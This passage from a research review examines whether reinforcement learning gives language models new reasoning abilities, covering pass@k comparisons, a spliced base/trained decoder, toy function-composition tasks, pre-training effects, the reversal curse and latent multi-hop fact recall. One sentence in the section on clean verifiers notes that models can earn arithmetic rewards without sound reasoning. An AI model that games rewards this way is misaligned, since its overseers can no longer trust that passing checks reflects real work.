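Another proposed cause is the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They started three separate runs from each copy, using reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

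When the model had been pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens, direct reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, direct reinforcement learning matched the standard two-stage sequence, even though its post-training included no worked solutions.

The two routes differed at larger k. In the two-stage sequence, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the loss of coverage comes from the supervised stage, not from reinforcement learning itself. They suggest that a model has less to discover once it has seen solutions to the training questions.

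But Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs had no supervised stage either, and their curves still crossed. The results more likely disagree because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone. On AIME problems, it led its base model by more than eight points up to 64 attempts. The lead shrank to 4.6 points at 128 attempts and disappeared at 256, so an evaluation that stopped at 32 would have found an expansion there too.

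The early successes also depended on the random seed. With fewer than 10 billion tokens of pre-training, some seeds led to failed runs, and Bansal and colleagues report the favourable ones. In one failed run at 4 billion tokens, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@32 got worse.

The study provides firmer evidence on how much reinforcement learning depends on earlier training. On MATH, which is harder than GSM8K, direct reinforcement learning stayed behind the two-stage sequence throughout. A model four times larger started from a better score but gained no more from training. Mixing 10 billion extra tokens, mostly mathematics, into pre-training made the gain much larger. In a separate test, sampling 64 attempts per problem instead of five led to about the same final scores. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32 when it used about 23 correct solutions per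 problem instead of one. These results fit the view that reinforcement learning builds on solutions the model can already reach, and that data are the more dependable way to add new ones.

### Which tokens carry the gain

A pass@k curve shows whether a model succeeds but not how training changed its answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for that change by having a base model write answers and overriding its choices at selected points. They used Qwen3-4B and a version trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME questions. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

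Their main tool is a decoder, a procedure for choosing each next token, that splices the two models together:

1. Both models read the problem and everything written so far.
2. Each model ranks the possible next tokens, and the decoder compares their top choices.
3. If the top choices agree, the decoder samples the next token from the base model in the ordinary way, so it may still pick something else.
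4. If they differ, the decoder writes the trained model's top choice.
5. The new token joins the text, and both models start again from step 1.

The two models' top token choices differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions raised pass@1 to 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval, 77% to 109%).

The 4% share of borrowed tokens does not measure how much reinforcement learning taught the model. The spliced answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 borrowed tokens, and each borrowed token became part of the text the base model continued from. The base model still wrote 96% of the tokens, but the spliced answers were nearly twice as long as the answers it wrote alone, which averaged 3,248 tokens.

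The decoder also needs the trained model at every step, to find the positions and to supply the tokens. When Zhang and colleagues began the answer with the trained model's usual first word and then used the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.74%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the trained model's choice of tokens.

The base model may be unlikely to make even a few good decisions by chance, because it has to get all of them right in the same answer. It is unknown how many of the 250 borrowed tokens matter in this way. In a sample of 38 successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

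One replacement had a large effect. The trained model habitually opens with "Alright", and so did every spliced answer. Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, raised pass@1 to 13.23%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. If researchers evaluate the base model without trying prompts as simple as "Alright", they will therefore attribute to training some ability that a single word can bring out.

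Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's preferences. Power sampling, a method from Karan and Du (2025), draws whole answers from a distribution proportional to

p(y)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability of answer y. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The exact distribution is too large to compute, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and keeps or rejects each change according to the probabilities.

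On MATH500 this raised the 4-billion-weight model's pass@1 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. On AIME it gave no consistent gain. It scored 9.58% on the 2024 problems, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.75%, against 9.58% for ordinary sampling, but taking the most probable token each time scored 13.33%. The limit of 8,192 tokens may have held scores down, since the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

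So the base model's most probable solutions to hard problems are often wrong. This rules out a simple version of the sharpening account, in which training only makes already probable solutions more probable. Training may still pick out correct solutions that the base model rarely writes because, unlike power sampling, it rewards correctness.

The spliced decoder also kept more of the base model's variety. The table shows the share of the 120 AIME problems solved in a separate run with more samples.

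| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Spliced decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the spliced decoder's lead over the trained model is statistically significant. Its lead over the base model falls just short of significance, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.5% of problems. The gain therefore came from combining the models within an answer. However, the decoder runs two models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts.

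The trained model's poor results at large k therefore understate the value of the choices it has learned. Reinforcement learning taught the model useful decisions and also made its answers more alike, but a model could learn these decisions with less loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the trained model has reasoning paths the base model could never have produced.

### Reasoning habits that base models already have

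Early reports on reasoning models highlighted habits such as checking a result, going back to an earlier step or trying another method. Some of these habits also appear in base models, which have had no reinforcement learning. The base model that flagged its negative number of residents checked its work twice. Zhang and colleagues recount that Gandhi and colleagues (2025) found backtracking and verification in base models more generally.

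Training does change how often these habits appear. Zhang and colleagues' base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer, and the trained model 5.7 times. But automatically inserting "Wait" whenever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula cut its pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%. Under a looser insertion rule, all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that training mainly teaches a model when to use habits it already has. The failed rules are consistent with this, since pausing to check helps only where something may have gone wrong, but they don't establish it, because most of the useful replacements may not have involved checking. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the idea more directly by keeping only the replacements that introduce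 a check, at the places the trained model chooses, and comparing them with a rule that inserts checks equally often.

Even if reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, that is still a substantial gain. A model that can check its results but rarely does so when needed will fail long problems even though it has every skill they require. Whether teaching it to check at the right moment elicits an existing capability or creates a new one depends on how often the model produced the full solution before training.

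### Small models, mathematics and a finite number of attempts

The models in these comparisons have 1 billion to 32 billion weights, and most belong to the Qwen family. Results for Llama sometimes differed. In Cai and colleagues' tests, plain RLVR cut Llama's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while Qwen3-8B improved. The training runs are also short compared with those of frontier developers, whose results need separate treatment.

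Most of the evidence comes from mathematics because answers are easy to check. Pre-training data already contain many worked solutions to mathematics problems, so a base model has more to draw on than it would in an unfamiliar field. The benchmarks are also small. One AIME year has 30 problems, so a single extra solution raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. In repeated tests, the pass@1 of Zhang and colleagues' base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

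If a base model matches the trained model at k = 256 or 1,024, the trained model's advantage on those problems was mostly reliability. The comparison cannot show whether training made success less rare on problems that neither model solves, which could matter a great deal to a later round of training. Nearly all these experiments also reward a single answer to a single question. Yue and colleagues suggest that models may get past the limits of their base if they are trained by acting over many turns and learning from the results, which their experiments did not include.

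## Training small models on tasks whose ingredients are known

When a public model starts solving a problem after reinforcement learning, it may have learned a new method, or its pre-training text may have included a similar solution. Researchers rarely know what that text contained, and more sampling cannot settle the question. To avoid this problem, some researchers invent a task, teach a small model the separate parts but not their combinations, and test whether further training teaches it the combinations.

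### Functions the model knows but has not combined

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters in a fixed way. One removes adjacent repeats, so "book" becomes "bok", and another reverses the string. Applying both in that order gives "kob". The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't have learned from pre-training text what they do.

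The researchers first taught the single functions to a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. They showed it each function's definition and collected its correct answers. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts and answers, so it had to store what each function's name meant. Finally, they divided the functions into two groups, trained the model further on problems from one group, and tested it on combinations from the other.

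One version of the model was trained on pairs of functions by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final string. Another was trained on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers and is then trained on the correct ones by supervised fine-tuning. A third was trained only on single functions, by reinforcement learning.

| Further training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
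|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to 15%.

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If its errors were independent and combining functions added no errors, it would solve about 73% of three-function problems, but it solved almost none. Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the wrong answers. In more than half, the model ignored the combination and dealt with only one function, and in over a third it misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its main remaining error was misapplying a single function. *Can Language Models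 Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also stresses the importance of recognising a composite task when the skills come from examples in the prompt.

Training on string functions also helped with a different task, Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model fine-tuned on the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on string functions, including pairs of them, raised this to 35% without further Countdown training. A model that had been trained on pairs of string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

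Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after training. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found on mathematics benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparisons found no lasting lead because the base models in those comparisons could already solve most of the problems.

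This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a feasible number of attempts, but not that the model learned to combine functions from nothing. Before reinforcement learning, it already solved 5% of three-function problems and, given enough attempts, many of the two-function problems. Training therefore had plenty of successes to reinforce, and the resulting procedure also worked on longer chains.

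The difficulty levels are also less precise than they appear. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task but removes functions that duplicate one another or leave most inputs unchanged. Yuan and colleagues' list has two functions that repeat a string, two that rotate it, and one that reverses the order of words, which does nothing to a single word. Some three-function problems may therefore need only two steps, and a function in the test group may duplicate one in the training group. These flaws make the absolute scores harder to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning, because both models were evaluated on the same tests.

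### Learning the separate skills first

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used a task closer to ordinary question answering. They invented thousands of biographies, taught a model some of the facts by fine-tuning, and supplied others only in the prompt. For example, the model might have to name the occupation of the business partner of a publication's new chief editor. It might read who the editor is in the prompt, then recall the partner and the partner's occupation from its weights.

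Researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model either on two separate skills, recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, or on questions that needed both. They then tested the model on new questions that needed both skills.

| Supervised fine-tuning on | Chains of relations seen in training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from training questions |
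|---|---|---|---|
| The two separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

Training directly on combined questions worked very well, but performance dropped when a question used an unfamiliar relation. The size of that drop is uncertain because an appendix gives a different figure, 7.8%, for what appears to be the same test.

Cheng and colleagues then gave each kind of model the same reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions. The model that had learned both skills separately nearly doubled its scores on all three tests. Models that had been fine-tuned on a smaller number of combined questions, chosen to give them similar starting scores, gained very little. Models that had learned only one skill also fell well short. When up to 512 attempts were allowed, the trained model kept its lead if it had started from the separate skills. If it had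 started from combined questions, it had lost its lead once 32 attempts were allowed.

The word "prerequisite" in the title is a little strong. The model with both skills already answered 24% to 35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning, so it could sometimes combine the skills. The models with only one skill still gained more than those fine-tuned on combined questions. The experiment does show that a model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how much it will gain.

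Supervised fine-tuning could also teach the model to combine the separate skills. When the model already had both, 50 examples that combined them were enough for a clear improvement with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With more data, supervised fine-tuning did best on familiar chains, while reinforcement learning scored more than twice as high on chains with unfamiliar relations.

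### Whether practising single steps is enough

Reinforcement learning might also help with long problems just by making each step more reliable, because the success rates of independent steps multiply. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a five-step problem, where raising the success rate of each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24% to 16.8%.

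They tested this on four invented algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's Cube. They trained models by reinforcement learning on single operations only, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Accuracy on the longer problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because, they argue, a model with a 0.24% success rate would fail all of 128 attempts. But such a model would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used on some tests. Calling the capability new therefore depends on stopping at 128 attempts.

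In other experiments, practice on single steps didn't carry over to tasks that combine them. Yuan and colleagues' model had learned the single functions well but still did not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought models above 69% on each skill, but that they mostly failed when a solution needed two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but that practice on single skills might not be enough for the combined tasks.

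Wang and colleagues' task was probably easier because its longer problems repeat one kind of operation in an ordinary expression. A pre-trained model can already work through such an expression one operation at a time, so its performance is limited by its accuracy on each step.

Training on combinations can also fail if the first ones are too long. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic modulo 11 with the digits replaced by arbitrary symbols. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five smaller ones. The model improved substantially if its supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without those examples, it didn't improve at all, although it could solve the smaller problems separately.

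Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The disagreement may come from where each study began reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, some of which their larger model already solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three or more.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) are more sceptical of reinforcement learning. Their models, which had up to 32 billion weights, learned to combine operations in a program-writing task during supervised fine-tuning. A handful of examples that allowed no shortcut was enough, while ten times as many with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations, which conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' results on three and four functions.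 Ma and Anand's results also suggest that the poor performance of rejection fine-tuning in Yuan and colleagues' study doesn't extend to supervised fine-tuning on well-chosen examples.

### Longer chains and new structures

A model that has practised applying two functions in a row may only need to repeat the same procedure once more to apply three. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) therefore separate two abilities. Length generalisation means solving longer problems than those in training. Compositional generalisation, as they use the term, means building a new structure from familiar parts at the same length.

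Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested them on longer ones. With 32 attempts at each puzzle, the model with 1.5 billion weights solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number puzzles. The model with 7 billion weights did only slightly better, at 75% and 45%.

To test whether the model could learn new structures, they removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number extensions. The trained model learned to use the pattern anyway, first with three numbers and then with four. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. So reinforcement learning taught the model when the form was useful, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' suggestion that training mainly teaches models when to use abilities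 they already have.

Some structures remained much harder than others. Take the numbers 6, 1, 3 and 4 with a target of 24. A solution is

6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24

A model writing this from left to right has to commit to "6 ÷" before it has written the part in brackets. The 1.5-billion-weight model's four-number answers were right 61% of the time when they had this general shape, with one number divided by an expression of the other three, and 88% of the time when they divided one pair of numbers by another. Park and colleagues found a different order of difficulty under supervised fine-tuning, so they attribute this order to reinforcement learning and not to the puzzles.

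### What pre-training has to supply

All these experiments except the training-data manipulations start from a public model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pre-training as well, by training models with 100 million weights from scratch on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated each problem from a graph of which quantities depend on which, so the researchers could count its operations and check every step of a solution. They marked an answer correct only if both the steps and the result were right.

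Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. The base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to rise.

On longer problems, the outcome depended on how hard the reinforcement learning problems were. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that such gains require training problems at the edge of what the model can do, and disappear when the problems are too easy or too hard. They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but solves within k attempts, and choosing again as the model improves.

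Krishnamurthy and colleagues found something similar in symbol arithmetic. They tested how well a model could work backwards from a result to an unknown starting value over six to nine steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised accuracy from 39% to 96%. Reinforcement learning on problems of two to five steps, the length already used in supervised fine-tuning, lowered it to 26%.

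Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much pre-training data from a setting a model needs before reinforcement learning can transfer a skill to it. The same calculation can appear in a problem about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pre-trained models mostly on one setting and added varying amounts of two-operation problems from a second. With none of the second setting, or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. With 1%, the model could solve problems of up to 20 operations in the second setting. If the percentage refers to tokens, 1% of 10 billion is still 100 million tokens.

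Mid-training improved the results further. The researchers compared reinforcement learning alone with a combination of reinforcement learning and mid-training on problems near the edge of the model's ability, using the same total compute for each. The combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems. This agrees with the theoretical argument that a model needs coverage, meaning some probability of producing correct solutions, before it can learn much from rewards.

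Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, varied the pre-training mixture to see which of a model's existing behaviours reinforcement learning would favour. Qu reports that reinforcement learning amplified patterns from the pre-training data across several algorithms and model sizes, so changing the mixture changed the results of post-training. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add that when the data contained several answer formats, the models in that study settled on one, which wasn't always the best.

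Amplifying existing patterns can still improve a model greatly if it learns which pattern suits which problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught one model to solve problems only by working forwards and another to use forward or backward reasoning at random. On six-to-nine-step problems, reinforcement learning raised the first model's score from 57% to 58% and the second's from 47% to 96%. The second model had learned to work forwards when a problem gave the starting value and backwards when it gave the result. The first never discovered backward reasoning and stayed at 11% on problems with an unknown starting value.

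### Two operations on a five-digit string

Qu's experiment uses two operations on five-digit strings. F rotates the string one place to the left, and G adds 3 to the first digit, modulo 10. Starting from 48210, F gives 82104, and G then changes the 8 to a 1, giving 12104. Applying G first gives 82107. Each test problem requires two to four operations, including both F and G. The model earns a reward only if every intermediate string and the final answer are correct.

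Qu fine-tuned three small models on different mixtures of F, G and combinations, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The table shows selected results on 150 test problems, averaged over three reinforcement learning runs.

| Model | Supervised training | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 before | pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
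| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | F and G separately | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | F only, then 300 combinations | 0.5% | 39.9% | 9.3% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-1.7B performed F and G perfectly on their own but never solved a combination of them, and it learned nothing from reinforcement learning at first. After a hundred worked combinations, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@64, so the model solved problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

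After training on 300 examples, before reinforcement learning began, the model already solved three quarters of the test problems on the first attempt. Only 22 different sequences of two to four operations contain both F and G, so 300 examples are enough to include each one about 14 times. Reinforcement learning then mostly made the model more reliable.

Gemma improved without any worked combinations, even though it had also failed every attempt on the test problems. Qu found the reason in the training logs. Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded in six of 128,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning still raised its score to almost 48%.

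### Three cases, and how well they settle the dispute

Qu predicts the effect of reinforcement learning from two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs its weakest step when given the correct intermediate result. Together they define three cases.

In the amplification case, the model can perform the steps and already finds complete solutions, so reinforcement learning mainly makes it more reliable. A composition-limited model can perform the steps but rarely or never combines them. It needs examples of combinations, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress, unless it happens to produce a few complete solutions during training. An acquisition-limited model lacks at least one step, and Qu recommends teaching the missing steps through mid-training or supervised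 fine-tuning before relying on rewards.

To find where a model gets stuck, Qu proposes giving it the first t steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If H(t) is that success rate, the gap is

H(t) − H(0)

A model that solves 80% of problems when started halfway through but only 1% from the beginning has a gap of 79 percentage points. It can evidently handle the later steps but has trouble reaching them.

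These cases explain much of the earlier disagreement. The mathematics comparisons by Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that base models could already solve, so the curves met at large k. Qu places Yuan and colleagues' functions in the composition-limited case, where reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves. That is correct for the longer chains in their tests, but their training problems belong under amplification because they were pairs that the starting model could already solve with enough attempts. Reinforcement learning amplified success on the pairs, and this made longer chains reachable. A model can therefore move from one case to another during training, and we can't tell from a single measurement beforehand whether it will.

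Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't establish that the second measurement, testing the separate steps, predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions already predicts. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on F and then on 300 combinations, scored about 1% on G alone. By Qu's criteria it lacked a necessary step, but it could use G inside some combinations, and reinforcement learning took it to about 40%. The other two models trained this way also improved.

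The rate of complete solutions also needs careful interpretation. On the test problems, Gemma looked the same as the Qwen models that learned nothing, and the difference could be explained only afterwards, from the training logs. Such an after-the-fact explanation is hard to refute, because any successful run must have sampled a success at some point. A fairer test would be to measure success on the training prompts, predict which runs will improve, and then carry them out. Qu proposes making such predictions but does not yet have a principled way to choose the thresholds between the cases.

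### Toy tasks, small models and clean verifiers

The control that makes these experiments informative also makes them unlike most real work. A programmer fixing a bug or a scientist planning an experiment has no list of the necessary steps, and several sets of steps might work. Qu's measurements depend on knowing the right way to break a task into steps. Yuan and colleagues caution that skills in realistic tasks have less clear boundaries, and leave tests on mathematics, code and science to later work. Park and colleagues made a small start on such tests with formal theorem proving, where a model trained by reinforcement learning tended to produce proofs with balanced parts and avoid the lopsided structures that were hard in Countdown.

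Most of the models have between 100 million and 8 billion weights. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, a narrow range. Yuan and colleagues' model ignored one of two functions, but larger models have probably seen too many combined tasks in pre-training to do that. For larger models, the useful lesson is that training depends on successes the model can reach. The particular numbers, such as 100 examples or a 1% share of pre-training, probably won't carry over.

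Answers to these tasks are also unusually easy to check. A program can compare strings or follow a calculation without error, whereas a test suite may miss a fault and a research plan may have no automatic check at all. Even in arithmetic, though, a model can earn its reward without sound reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this happened less often when correct steps were rewarded.

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers taught the models the elementary skills before starting reinforcement learning. When Qu taught models only F, they never solved a problem that also needed G, even after reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale reinforcement learning could teach a model both the single functions and how to combine them.

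## What models can infer from facts learned in training

A model fine-tuned on a new fact can usually repeat it when asked. The fact is much more useful if it also changes the model's answers to other questions. For example, a model trained on the fact that a woman has moved to Tokyo should also answer that she lives in Japan. To test for this, researchers train a model on invented facts and ask questions whose answers follow from those facts but appear nowhere in the training data. Because the facts are invented, the model can't have memorised the answers during pre-training.

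### Facts that work in only one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts, and always after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

After training on descriptions followed by names, the largest GPT-3 model gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions. After training on names followed by descriptions, it gave the correct description for 50.0% of names, a lower score partly because a description is harder to match exactly. When the questions reversed the training order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%. When asked who directed a film, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better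 than smaller ones on reversed questions, and neither training on more facts nor adding examples that stated other facts in both orders helped.

The way models are trained explains much of this failure. Training on "A is B" raises

log P(A) + log P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B after A. The sum doesn't contain P(A | B), the probability of the name after the description. For a reader who takes the sentence as a fact about the world, Bayes' rule connects the two:

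P(A | B) = P(B | A) P(A) / P(B)

But a model computes each probability separately, based on the text in front of it, so the results need not obey this rule. Berglund and colleagues suggest, as a sketch rather than a full explanation, that the weight update stores information about B in the model's representation of A, with no pressure to store information about A in its representation of B. A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily infer "B is A", so the failure isn't one of logic.

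The same asymmetry appears with real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of famous people 79% of the time, but given the parents' names, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. Web text probably mentions Tom Cruise before his mother far more often than the reverse. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and its later training may make it less likely to identify private individuals. But Llama base models, which had no such later training, showed the same gap.

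Later work found ways to reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The models became far better at reversal with the same amount of computation. They also explain why the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens: most facts appear so rarely that many occur in only one order. These methods all change the training data or the objective, so the original result still holds for ordinary left-to-right training.

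### Combining two facts without writing anything down

Researchers have also tested whether a model can combine two facts it learned separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented pairs of facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked models where Russ's spouse was born. They made 693 such pairs, wrote each fact as questions and answers in 30 wordings, and put the two facts of a pair in separate documents. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the two-step question and its answer in the training data, to teach the models how to answer such questions. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

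Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts and did well on the two-step questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, which was close to 0%. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the correct city was no more probable than an answer taken from another question. Qu's small Qwen3 model similarly performed each string operation perfectly but never combined them.

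The order in which the model stores the facts doesn't seem to explain this failure. Text passes through a transformer's layers once for each new token, so the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first fact into the early layers and the second into later ones. Accuracy stayed at chance, even when they added a training signal that pushed the model to represent the spouse internally.

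Llama answered some two-step questions correctly when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is hard to interpret because the model may have learned a direct link from the subject of the question to the answer, skipping the step in between.

Models succeeded more clearly when they had to combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama, for example, that a fictitious Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. Llama could have learned who created Scala during pre-training. Across 63 kinds of question, it recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real facts about 65% of the time. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. If its errors on the two facts were independent, it knew both facts for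 about 64% of the questions and combined them in roughly a third of those cases.

Models can do considerably better when both facts come from pre-training. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Greenblatt chose combinations that were unlikely to appear in any document and ensured that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions. The table gives results for two newer models, with and without filler tokens (here, a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question).

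| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with filler | Three steps | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute before answering.

Every model Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's score fell from 60% on two-step questions to 34% on three-step questions. If a fourth step had lowered the score by the same proportion, it would have been about 19%. The sharper drop could reflect a limit on how many lookups in a row fit into a model's layers, but the four-step questions also draw on a different mix of facts, so the drop alone doesn't establish such a limit.

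Retrieving facts from the weights seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 chained two or three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. That task is easier because the model only has to match strings. Models also did better at adding up several recalled numbers than at chaining the same number of lookups, so recalling facts in sequence is harder than recalling the same number in parallel.

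There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are inflated, because its developer doesn't let users turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed the reasoning by writing the start of Gemini's answers, and marked any response that still included reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may sometimes have reasoned without the service reporting it.

Even so, models have clearly improved. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to combine facts in this way, and proposed asking for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini got it right 80% of the time with filler tokens, and Opus 4.5 never did. But newer models aren't always better at this, since Opus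 4 beat the later Opus 4.5 on the main set of questions.

### Why facts from fine-tuning combine less well

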